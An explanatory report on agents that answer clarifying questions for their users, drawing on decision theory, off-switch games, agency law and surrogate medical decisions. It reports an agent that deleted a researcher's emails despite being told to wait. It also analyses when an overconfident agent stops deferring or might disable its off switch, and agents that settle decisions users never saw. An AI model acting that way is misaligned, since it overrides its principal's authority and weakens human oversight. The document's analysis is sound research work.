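# AI agents that answer questions on a person's behalf: how well they know the person, and what the person must still decide

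## The task: an agent that answers the questions its user would be asked

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a file system or a browser, that carries out work over many steps. People usually describe that work in a few sentences, which leave many details unspecified. When a detail is missing, the agent can guess, or it can stop and put a *clarifying question* to its *principal*, the person whose wishes it should carry out. Answering takes the principal's time. In *The Decision Packet* (2026), a developer who runs several agents counts fourteen interruptions from a single sweep for broken links, each of which stopped the agent until the developer answered. A second model, trained on or told about the principal, could answer in the principal's place. Whether that can work depends on how well the second model can predict the principal's answers, whether the principal had an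 answer to begin with, and whether an answer was all the agent needed.

### The grilling skill

Software developers already have a practice that produces many such questions. Coding agents load *skills*, short text files of instructions for one kind of task, and the software teacher Matt Pocock has written one that makes the agent interview its user before it builds anything. The version he printed in *My 'Grill Me' Skill Went Viral* (2026) was a few lines long. By August he had developed it into the method described in *The /grilling Skill* (2026). The registry skills.sh lists 1.1 million installs since June 2026, Anthropic includes Pocock's collection in its plugin directory, and the AI developer Nous Research has copied the rules nearly word for word into its own agent. Installs do not show how many people complete an interview, but there is clearly interest in the idea.

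The running example is an engineer who asks a coding agent to plan how a clinic's booking system should delete old patient accounts. Pocock has the agent treat such a plan as a *design tree*, in which every decision leads to further decisions that depend on it. For example, the clinic might keep a record for either two or seven years after a patient's last visit. If it chooses seven, someone has to decide where to store the extra five years of records and who may open them, which wouldn't be necessary if it chose two.

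The *frontier* is the set of decisions whose prerequisites the user has already settled. These are the only decisions the agent can ask about without guessing at answers it has not heard. In each *round*, the agent asks about the whole frontier at once. The user's answers add new decisions to the frontier, and the agent then works out the next round. Pocock says thirteen questions typically take about three rounds, and in *The /grill-me Skill* (2026) he calls forty-six questions over four rounds an ordinary session.

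The agent numbers each question and recommends an answer, so the user can reply to a whole round in a line or two. Pocock added the recommendations to save time, because when the good answer is obvious, the user "can just say 'yes'". Sometimes, though, the recommended answer is "no", so the user has to say "no" to agree. The copy of the skill on skills.sh addresses this by telling the agent to word every question so that "yes" accepts the recommendation.

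When the frontier is empty, the agent must still wait for the user to confirm that the two share an understanding before it acts. Pocock notes that weaker models tend to skip this last step.

The agent picks the frontier by judgement, without computing a graph, so it can ask two questions together and find out later that one answer should have changed the other. *The Design Concept*, a set of personal notes on the method, connects the tree to the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who doubted that anyone can draw it in full beforehand for a novel system, because the goals shift as the design proceeds. When a model answers in the user's place, its early answers determine which questions the agent asks later. If the model wrongly answers "two years" for the clinic, the agent never asks who may open the older records, and nobody notices that the question is missing.

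The most important rule here is that the agent finds the facts and the user makes the decisions. When the files can answer a question, the agent sends a sub-agent to look and asks the rest of the round in the meantime. When a question calls for a decision, the agent must wait for the user. Pocock considers an agent that answers these questions itself to be malfunctioning. He sees this most often when another skill starts the interview to resolve a ticket and the agent treats the ticket as permission to proceed.

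Users have asked Pocock for an unattended version that would read a GitHub issue (a posted bug report or request) and reply with one memo of decisions. He declined. He writes that an interview nobody answers "has produced the agent's opinion rather than yours".

This seems right as an argument against an agent that consults its own judgement. Its implications for a model that tries to answer as the user would are less obvious. If that model predicts well, the memo would contain neither the agent's opinion nor anything the user had actually said.

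### Who asks, who answers, who decides

In a grilling session, the agent asks questions, and the user both answers and decides. The two feel like a single act because an engineer who replies "seven years" has also chosen seven years. They become separate when something other than the user supplies the answer, as in several tools developers have already built.

The simplest is *auto-grill-me*, a skill for the point in an interview when the user's last several replies have all amounted to "yes, obviously". From then on, the agent asks itself each question, chooses the option it would recommend and notes the assumption behind it. Its choice stands unless the user sees something wrong and interrupts in time. The registry shows one install, so the skill is evidence only that the idea exists.

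Garry Tan's *autoplan* is part of gstack, a far more popular set of skills, and merges the roles more carefully. It puts a plan through as many as four reviews that would otherwise ask the user 15 to 30 questions, and it answers nearly all of them from six fixed principles, such as preferring the more complete option and reusing existing code. The agent settles silently whatever has one clearly right answer. Where reasonable people could disagree, it picks an option and shows the pick to the user at a final approval. Two things it may never settle alone: the premises of the plan, and any case in which two different models both think the user's stated direction should change. Tan's instructions are frank that the principles replace the user's judgement. They are also the same six for everybody, so the answers represent no particular user. (In March 2026 a contributor proposed on GitHub to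 calibrate them from each user's overrides.)

A fair defence of *autoplan* against Pocock's objection is that its users asked for this. Someone who types "make the decisions for me" has decided to delegate, and the final approval lets them take back parts of that decision. But it is unclear how much that one choice covers, and the problem grows with every question the user never sees.

Separating the roles in the design also doesn't ensure that they stay separate in practice. In *Reflections on "Grill Me"*, a solo developer who uses Pocock's original skill a lot reports usually accepting the recommended answer and not always thinking critically about the questions. The developer calls this an inversion of control, in which the AI directs the thinking and uses the person to fill gaps. This is one person's account, but Pocock also warns that a user who answers "agreed" forty times ends up with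 a plan the agent wrote and has decided nothing.

### Predicted answers and confirmed answers

A *principal model* is a representation of one person's preferences, used to predict what that person would answer or choose. gstack's */plan-tune* builds a very crude one. It asks a developer five questions, such as whether they would rather ship something small or build the complete version, and stores each answer as a number, about 0.25 for an answer near one pole and 0.85 for an answer near the other. It also logs what the developer actually chooses, derives a second profile from those choices, and reports the gap between the two. In the first version, no other skill acts on either profile, but the developer can already mark a question "never ask". The agent then takes its own recommended option, which may not be the one the developer would have picked.

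One of the more elaborate agents is the *digital twin*, a language model given data on a real person and asked to respond as that person would. Its *match rate* is the share of the person's actual choices that it predicts correctly. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user in a test or in training and, unlike a digital twin, usually doesn't represent a particular person.

A principal model predicts how a person would answer a question before the person has seen it. This *predicted answer* differs from the recommended answer in a grilling session, which is the agent's view of what would be best. A small fork of the skill on skills.sh prints the two side by side, as "your usual" and "my pick". For the clinic, the agent might recommend seven years as the cautious choice but predict that the engineer will want two, because the engineer habitually trims data wherever possible.

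*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office and technical work, makes the same distinction between professional competence and fidelity to a person. Two analysts can read the same records and reach different conclusions because they accept different trade-offs, and a twin of one analyst should reach the conclusion that analyst would. The survey proposes testing a twin on cases it has not seen, comparing its decisions with those the real person makes from similar information, and scoring this separately from the quality of the work. The scores should be separate because a model that gives excellent advice may be poor at predicting what a stubborn client will decide.

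A *confirmed answer* is an answer the person gave, or a prediction the person saw and accepted. *The Decision Packet* considers in detail what should count as acceptance. It describes a web page that lists an agent's open questions, one per row. Each row marks the agent's recommendation but never pre-selects it. If it did, a person could copy the untouched page back to the agent, and the record would look complete even though the person had chosen nothing. The record also shows when the person accepted many rows with one click. The software ties every answer to a fingerprint of the full set of options and their stated consequences, so an old "yes" does not carry over to a proposal that has changed.

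The developer admits that none of this measures attention, since someone can click a single option without understanding it. The first version of one fifteen-row packet collected no decisions because the agent had written the rows in its own jargon. After a rewrite in plain language, the developer decided all fifteen in one pass. So a confirmed answer is better than a predicted one, but its value depends on how clearly the question was written.

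### Four kinds of question

Pocock's split between facts and decisions is enough for an interview with the user present, but it is too coarse for a model that stands in for the user. "Decisions" then covers things the model might know, things nobody knows yet, and things that knowledge cannot settle. This report extends his split to four parts, a division he has not proposed.

- A *fact question* is one that files, records or the world can settle. Which database tables hold the patient accounts? The agent can look, and a model of the engineer would only reproduce the engineer's guess.
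- A *settled preference* is a preference the person already holds and has shown in words or past choices. The engineer has a style for naming tables and functions, visible in years of code, and a model that has read the code can probably predict the next name.
- An *open decision* is a choice on which the person has not yet formed a view. Suppose the engineer has never thought about whether a clinic should keep records for two years or seven.
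- *Authorisation* is permission to act, which only someone entitled to give it can give. Running the deletion needs it, however good the plan.

Real questions mix these. A law or contract may set a minimum period for keeping records, and that part of the retention question is a fact the agent should look up before asking anyone.

The line between settled preferences and open decisions is the hardest to see from outside, but there is some evidence on how often people have yet to decide. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. They were asked about ten features, such as price, neckline and material, and for each one could either answer or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. All 25 asked for help on at least one feature. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples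 and in 75% after an explanation. If a preference appears only after an explanation, it presumably did not exist earlier for a model to predict. The task was imaginary and the stakes were low, so the percentages will not carry over to a clinic, but people probably need at least as much help to say what they want in a retention policy as in a sweater.

The study also found that no feature except gender fell into the same class for everyone, which is a bigger problem for automation. One person could answer straight away where another needed examples. Whether a question is open therefore depends on the person as much as on the question, and an agent cannot tell from the wording. An engineer who has built three booking systems may well have a settled view on retention. A principal model will produce a fluent answer whether or not an engineer has a view, but if the engineer has none yet, there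 is no view for the answer to match.

Pocock finds the same limit in practice. Some questions, such as how an interaction should feel, cannot be answered by talking, so he advises building a throwaway version and looking at it. He also counts "I don't know" as a real answer. A principal model should be able to give that answer too, and then pass the question to the person, which is called *escalation*.

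Authorisation differs from the other three kinds because even a perfect prediction does not supply it. An agent may correctly predict that the engineer would agree to the deletion, but somebody still has to give permission. Tool builders mostly make the same distinction. *The Decision Packet* separates a choice about a proposed change from permission to publish, deploy or delete, and its recorder leaves authorisation marked as not granted even when the answers match perfectly. In gstack, the agent asks before an irreversible or destructive step even under a "never ask" setting. People can also give permission in advance. An agent with a standing instruction to repair obvious broken links need not ask about each one, but its permission comes from that instruction and extends only as far as the instruction does.

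The agent acts for the engineer, but the engineer cannot settle the retention period alone because the clinic's records officer and its head must also agree. Even a perfect model of the engineer would include what those two want only as the engineer understands it. Nous Research's *Decision Questionnaire*, which adapts another of Pocock's skills, addresses part of this problem. When a decision depends on someone else's facts or judgement, the agent writes a questionnaire for the user to give that person. This would get the records officer's knowledge to the engineer, but it would not help much if the officer answered seven years and the head of the clinic answered two.

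## When to ask and when to answer from the model: the decision theory

An agent with a principal model can answer a question from the model or ask the person. In decision theory, the choice depends on whether the chance to act better after asking is worth the person's time.

### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give AI agents a rule that decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. The agent starts with a probability for each thing the person might want. For every action open to it, it averages the utility over those possibilities, and the highest average is the value of acting now. It then works out what would happen if it asked. For each answer the person might give, it updates its probabilities, picks the best action in light of that answer and notes the expected utility. Averaging over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each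 is, gives the value of acting after asking. The question is worth the difference:

*value of asking = expected utility of the best action chosen after the answer − expected utility of the best action chosen now*

The agent asks the engineer when the expected value of the answer exceeds *c*, the cost of interrupting. That expected value is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same action, so an agent can be very unsure what the engineer thinks about something and still have no reason to ask.

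The rule becomes simple when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the clinic's engineer wants old accounts kept for either two years or seven, and the principal model predicts "two". Let *p* be the chance that this is right and *L* the loss if the agent acts on it and it is wrong. Acting on the prediction has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Asking costs *c* and, if the engineer answers correctly, removes the loss. So the agent should ask when

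*(1 − p) × L > c*

or, put differently, unless *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. Say an interruption costs $5 of the engineer's time. If a mistake would cost $400, the agent should ask unless the prediction is more than 98.75% likely to be right. If a mistake would cost $20, 75% is enough. Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below one fixed level. A fixed level of 90% is correct only for mistakes that cost ten times as much as the interruption, here $50.

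This version assumes that both mistakes cost the same, but for a clinic they would not. Deleting records too early might cost $400, and keeping them too long might cost $20. If the model gives "two years" a 90% chance, the expected loss is $40 for deleting at two years and $18 for keeping everything for seven. An agent that can't ask should therefore keep the records for seven years, even though it expects the engineer to say two. Asking is worth $18, the expected loss it would avoid.

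Dong and colleagues tested the full rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In the flight task, which comes closest to a principal model, the agent saw five of a traveller's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed low-stakes guesses with high-stakes diagnoses, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty per question was 0.05. But when the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities would not, on average, do worse by asking than by never asking, so this agent probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

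### When the reported confidence is wrong

The *p* in the formula is the actual probability that the prediction is right, but the agent has only the model's reported confidence. Suppose a principal model's reported confidence is 95% but its predictions are right 74% of the time, a match rate that researchers have measured for one such model. On the $20 question, the agent computes an expected loss of $1 and doesn't ask. The true expected loss is $5.20, slightly more than the $5 cost of asking.

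| Cost of a mistake | Loss the agent computes (95%) | True expected loss (74%) | What the agent does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.50 | $2.60 | answers from the model | answer from the model |
| $20 | $1.00 | $5.20 | answers from the model | ask |
| $80 | $4.00 | $20.80 | answers from the model | ask |
| $400 | $20.00 | $104.00 | asks | ask |

With these numbers, overconfidence causes harm when a mistake would cost between about $19 and $100, because the agent should ask but treats the decision as too small to ask about. Below that range, answering from the model is right anyway, and above it, the agent asks despite its overconfidence.

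Language models do seem to err toward overconfidence. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared GPT-5.1's reported confidence with its success rate across five sets of tasks and three ways of eliciting the confidence. Reported confidence was too high in every combination, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. GPT-5.1 is an older model, and the confidence concerned finishing a task rather than predicting a person, so the size of the gap won't apply to a principal model.

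Matsnev proposes that the agent report two numbers, its confidence in the next action and how much the request leaves open, and ask the user a question when the second reaches 0.5. A low confidence score alone could mean either that the task is hard or that the request is vague, and only vagueness calls for a question. On household tasks where half the requests had a detail removed, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence figure on a combined measure of asking when needed and staying quiet otherwise. But the results are sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 cut the share of vague household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 62% to under 4%, while a DeepSeek model did best at 0.75. At the standard threshold, GPT-5.1 asked about only around one in ten vague shopping requests. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

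Another approach trains the agent to ask informative questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for asking questions whose answers raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. Adding this model to five agents raised their average success on simulated customer-service tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. When the researchers varied how many questions the agent could ask, success peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell, apparently because unnecessary exchanges distracted the agent. The training needs a simulated user whose goal is known in advance. It also rewards questions that reveal more about the goal even when the answers don't change what the agent should do.

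A more direct repair would be to set *p* from the model's record instead of its reported confidence. If the engineer has confirmed 74% of the predictions that the model made with 95% confidence, *p* is 0.74. To collect that record, the agent would have to ask some questions that it would skip under the formula, because otherwise it can't find out how often its confident predictions are wrong.

### Errors over a whole plan

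Suppose a grilling session has thirteen questions. If a model answers each with 90% reliability and its errors are independent, the chance that all thirteen answers are right is 0.9^13, or about 25%. At 95% reliability, it is about 51%. For a 95% chance of getting all thirteen right, the model would need to be about 99.6% reliable on each question. In a session of forty-six questions, 95% reliability gives about a 9% chance that every answer is right.

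Whether this matters depends on how the losses combine. Suppose each wrong answer costs $20 and the engineer can fix it separately. At 90% reliability, the thirteen answers have a total expected loss of $26, while asking the engineer all thirteen questions would cost $65. It makes sense to let the model answer, even though the plan probably contains a mistake. If instead any single mistake ruins a plan worth $400, the expected loss is about $298, and it makes sense to spend the $65 on asking. An agent that still counts each wrong answer as a $20 loss will answer from the model when it should ask.

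The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the model has misjudged how cautious the engineer is, it will probably get several answers wrong for the same reason. Shared causes like this raise the chance of a flawless plan above 25%. In the extreme case, where the thirteen answers are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 90%. The average number of wrong answers per plan is still 1.3, but the errors are concentrated in the 10% of plans where all thirteen answers are wrong. Errors could also rarely occur together, which would make a flawless plan less likely than independence implies.

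Some questions are worth more than the formula suggests because their answers share causes. One confirmed answer about caution gives the agent evidence about the other twelve, so an early question can save several times what it costs. Asking early also helps because later decisions in the design tree depend on earlier ones. If a wrong retention period costs $20 by itself but also means redoing four later decisions at $20 each, the loss is $100, and the model needs to be 95% reliable instead of 75% before the agent should answer without asking.

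### Why an uncertain agent defers

In the rules above, the agent asks because a designer has told it to weigh costs and benefits. Another line of theory derives the same behaviour from the agent's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot, now called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it. The paper proves that, under an optimal joint strategy, the robot needs only the current state of the world and its current probabilities over what the human wants. A principal model serves as those probabilities.

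The theory also explains why an agent learns less from watching a person than from being taught by one. In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, which are worth 1.00. A robot that assumes the human is simply working efficiently will infer a preference for staples of unknown strength and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot learns that the two are nearly equal in value and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

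Most of what a principal model learns from, such as an engineer's old code, was produced to get work done, not to teach anyone. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with shared rewards, a robot that takes a teaching human literally does better than one that looks for lessons in the behaviour of a human who isn't teaching. A principal model built from logs should therefore probably take them at face value.

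In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) apply the idea to a robot that can defer to a human. The robot can carry out a plan, propose it and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Suppose the clinic's agent gives a deletion plan a 90% chance of being worth $100 to the engineer and a 10% chance of costing $400. Carrying it out is worth $50 on average. If the agent proposes the plan and the engineer stops it whenever it would do harm, the average is $90. The $40 gain is the 10% chance of a mistake times its $400 cost, the same (1 − *p*) × *L* as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The game assigns no cost to waiting, so a real agent would still have to subtract *c* from the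 gain.

The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. Suppose the engineer makes the wrong call 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth $77, still well above the $50 from going ahead. But if the agent becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead appears to be worth $95 and waiting only $88.70, so the agent stops deferring even though the engineer is as competent as before. If the real chance is still 90%, the agent loses $27 on average by not waiting, only because its model of the engineer is wrong.

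For a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve, the incentive to wait is

*σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)*

Here σ² is the variance of the estimate, E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the plan's real value, μ is the expected value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If approval does not respond to value, the first term disappears and asking gains nothing. This is the case with the user who replies "agreed" forty times without reading. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes in discussing this result that a robot that is too uncertain checks so often that it is of little use.

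The proof also does not cover an agent that has a principal model. In the game, the human's decision is the only source of information about what the human wants, and a principal model is another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Delegating a whole class of questions

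People often delegate in bulk, before they know which questions will arise. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when this is rational if the agent's aims may differ from the person's. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning which decisions it can take on.

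To hand over every possible decision, a person must trust the agent totally, even when their aims match. This means that if the person learned that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, the person would expect at least that amount too, whatever the quantity. When their aims may differ, the agent must prefer one act to another whenever the person would prefer it after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, and hardly any agent will meet this standard.

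Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can peek at another box and rule out one of the three values, but his own payoff is hers plus 4 or minus 3, and she doesn't know which. Across the paper's twelve equally likely cases, Bob's choices earn Alice about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. (The paper gives Bob a worse score because its sum leaves out some of the gains in its own table, but the conclusion is the same.) If Bob's aims matched hers, his choices would earn her about 2.33. His extra information raises her average by 0.33, but his different aims lower it by 0.42.

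The answer can reverse when the agent has more options than the person. In another example, Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open five, including two that always pay. They have the same beliefs and aims, but she averages 0.67 per box and he averages 1.90. Similarly, an agent that doesn't have to wait for answers gets more work done, which may outweigh some wrong predictions. It may also make decisions that the person would never have risked.

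This supports giving a principal model permission by type of question, such as letting it name database tables but not set retention periods. The theory assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true of people or neural networks. They suggest learning from repeated delegation which choices turn out well, but this helps less as the stakes rise, because each mistake does more harm.

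### Several agents and one person

The cost of asking isn't really a constant $5, because a person who runs several agents can answer only so many questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this case. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search the records for that information, do work that doesn't need it, or wait. It can also queue a question for the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all have a cost.

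An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than an idle one, because it can work while it waits, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from that work. In one worked example, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves can also increase the number of answers the person gives, while lowering the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

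They also prove that no rule giving each question a fixed priority score is always optimal. Suppose question A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while question B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't in the records. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a question C that only the person can answer is also waiting, the person should answer B first. A's agent can search the records in the meantime, and if it finds the answer, the person can go on to C.

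The proposed Pairwise Coordination Policy computes how much more each pair of tasks costs when the two share one person than when each has its own. It adds these amounts to the costs of the single tasks and picks the plan with the lowest estimated total. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking. Much of that gain comes from weighing each agent's own options properly, since a version that ignores the queue was only 1.24% above the optimum. With 48 tasks, however, the full policy's cost was 12% lower than that version's.

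Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the full policy cost 11% less on average than the version that ignores the queue, but the result varied widely across only ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available and searching was still expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same.

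These policies don't settle when to answer from a principal model. In this theory, a search either finds the right answer or visibly fails, so an agent never acts on a guess, but a model's wrong prediction looks just like a right one. The theory does improve the estimate of *c*, the cost of asking, which should include the delay that a question causes elsewhere. A model therefore needs less accuracy to answer for busier people. If the delay raises *c* from $5 to $25, the reliability needed for a $100 question falls from 95% to 75%.

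### What the formula leaves out

All of this theory assumes that the person already has an answer. In the assistance game, the human learns the reward before the first move, and the reward never changes. When the person has not yet decided, no such answer exists, so *p* has no clear meaning. The formula also measures a question's value only by the information the agent gets from the person. It omits the value of making the person think, which is much of the reason for a grilling session.

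The right to decide doesn't enter the calculation either. Suppose a principal model is 99% reliable about whether the engineer would approve a deletion, and a wrong deletion costs $400. The expected loss is $4 and asking costs $5, so by this calculation the agent should delete the records without asking. Dong and colleagues say that users must keep control over whether to answer questions, but they say so in an ethics statement, outside the formula.

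Raising *L* to reflect the seriousness of acting without permission would not fix this, because *L* counts only when the prediction is wrong. A sufficiently accurate model can always bring (1 − *p*) × *L* below *c*, the burden of asking. Even a correct prediction does not give the agent permission, so the rule would need a separate term for the lack of permission, *A*, that does not shrink as accuracy improves. The agent would then ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* + *A* > *c*. If *A* is larger than *c*, the agent always asks, however accurate its model is. But the theory provides no way to set *A*, and it is not obvious that permission should have a numerical value at all.

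## Predicting a person's choice and having the authority to make it

Long before AI agents existed, people had others buy, sell and sign for them. *Agency law* governs these relationships, including when an agent has permission to act. The standard summary of the American rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which courts often follow although it is not a statute. Under these rules, correctly guessing what the principal (the person the agent acts for) wants does not by itself give the agent permission.

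### Where permission comes from

Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it. The belief must also accord with the principal's *manifestations*, meaning what the principal has said or done towards the agent. A model of the principal can help the agent judge what the principal wishes, but the manifestations requirement restricts where the agent's belief can come from.

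An online law textbook, Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), has an example. An assistant in a bicycle shop reads in a trade magazine that shop owners typically want their assistants to fetch them coffee, so the assistant buys a $5 coffee on the owner's account. The owner may well have wanted one. The assistant still probably had no actual authority, because the belief came from the magazine. (The answer is only "probably" because hiring someone as an assistant might itself communicate that fetching coffee is part of the job.)

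A principal model that predicts from what similar people prefer is in the same position as the assistant. If 97% of engineers would approve deleting accounts that have been idle for two years, the clinic's agent can reasonably predict that the clinic's engineer would too, but that engineer has not given permission. A model trained on this engineer's code and messages is a harder case. The evidence comes from the right person, but the engineer wrote the code to run a booking system, not to tell an agent what it may delete. The engineer's dealings with the agent are probably evidence of permission. If the engineer has watched the agent delete test accounts every Friday for a year without objecting, the agent can reasonably infer permission to delete test accounts this Friday.

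The law lets an agent infer a good deal within a task. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) discusses, extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy fuel without asking, but not a games console. The agent should also interpret an instruction the way it knows the principal means it. A principal model is useful here because it helps the agent interpret a permission the principal actually gave. If the engineer's messages show that "clean up" always means "archive", an agent told to clean up old accounts should archive them.

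An act can carry out a permission and also go beyond it. In another of the textbook's cases, a photographer lets a manager endorse and deposit cheques. One cheque has a line on the back stating that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher who sent it. The manager understands the job as depositing money, so under section 2.02 the release seems to fall outside the manager's authority, whether or not the photographer would have agreed to it. A deletion plan could cause the same problem if removing old accounts also cancelled refunds the clinic owes patients.

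Prediction has a larger role in ending authority than in creating it. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree, even if the principal hasn't communicated those circumstances. So if the agent predicts that the engineer would object, that can be a reason to stop, even under a standing instruction. But the agent cannot use predicted approval in place of an instruction that the engineer never gave.

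The principal can also revoke authority at any time, with a few exceptions, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a user's right to let an AI agent operate an online account by the same conditions: the user grants the authority, limits its scope and can withdraw it. A principal model might keep predicting "yes" after the engineer has withdrawn permission, and the agent would have to ignore that prediction.

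The best argument for letting a model answer is that the principal can authorise it. If the engineer tells the agent to follow the model's predictions when it names database tables, the agent's belief does rest on something the engineer communicated. The Restatement's rule on consent to conflicts of interest offers an analogy for how broad such an instruction can be. The principal can consent to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work, but the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgement. Naming tables is a specified type of act, whereas "answer everything as I would" is too broad to qualify. The agent would presumably have to disclose how often the model is wrong. The theory of Herrmann and colleagues also favours delegating one kind of decision at a time.

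Some acts cannot be delegated, even with explicit permission. A witness cannot send someone else to swear to what the witness saw. Under section 3.04, an agent who performs such an act has not performed it for the principal. Suppose a rule required the clinic's records officer to review and sign each deletion personally. If an agent perfectly predicted the officer's approval and added the signature, nobody would have reviewed the deletion.

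### Who answers for the result

These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) agree that the law treats software as an instrument of its user. They see agency law as a template for the duties that legislators should create.

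Someone can still be responsible for what the software does. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing doctrines attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable human principals. Other legal scholars are less sure that the analogy with human agents holds. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that several parties control an AI agent, and each can build in preferences that differ from the user's. If the clinic's agent deletes the wrong records, the parties involved include the engineer who gave it the task, the clinic that allowed it into the system, the company that supplied it and perhaps another company that trained the model inside it.

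The clinic may also have to honour a commitment that nobody there approved. Under agency law, an agent has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission and that belief comes from something the principal communicated. Suppose the clinic tells a storage company to deal with its agent, and the agent buys seven years of storage because it predicts that the engineer would want it. By the same reasoning, the company could hold the clinic to the contract even if the engineer had told the agent not to buy anything. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, such misunderstandings are currently likely because an agent logs in with its user's credentials and looks to the other side like the user.

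A human agent who exceeded authority in this way would have breached a duty to the clinic, which could seek compensation. A program has no assets, so the clinic bears the loss unless a contract or statute shifts it to the provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They would also require the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, but not before every action, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

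In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told an agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. She might have approved every deletion, but the agent would still have disobeyed her instruction to wait.

### Deciding for patients who have lost capacity

Medicine has the longest record of people answering for someone else. When an adult can no longer make decisions, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a close relative. In many places, the surrogate must follow the standard of *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches it. Experiments can test how well surrogates answer the counterfactual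 question, but not whether the moral claim is true.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In each study, patients said whether they would want a particular treatment in hypothetical situations where they could not decide, such as a months-long coma after a stroke. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

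Later evidence on whether discussion improves surrogates' predictions is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%, and it includes studies in which they predicted better after hearing the patient's views. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to answer that they did not know. If so, talking to the patient may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. Interviews and tests in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* also suggest that people try to follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside.

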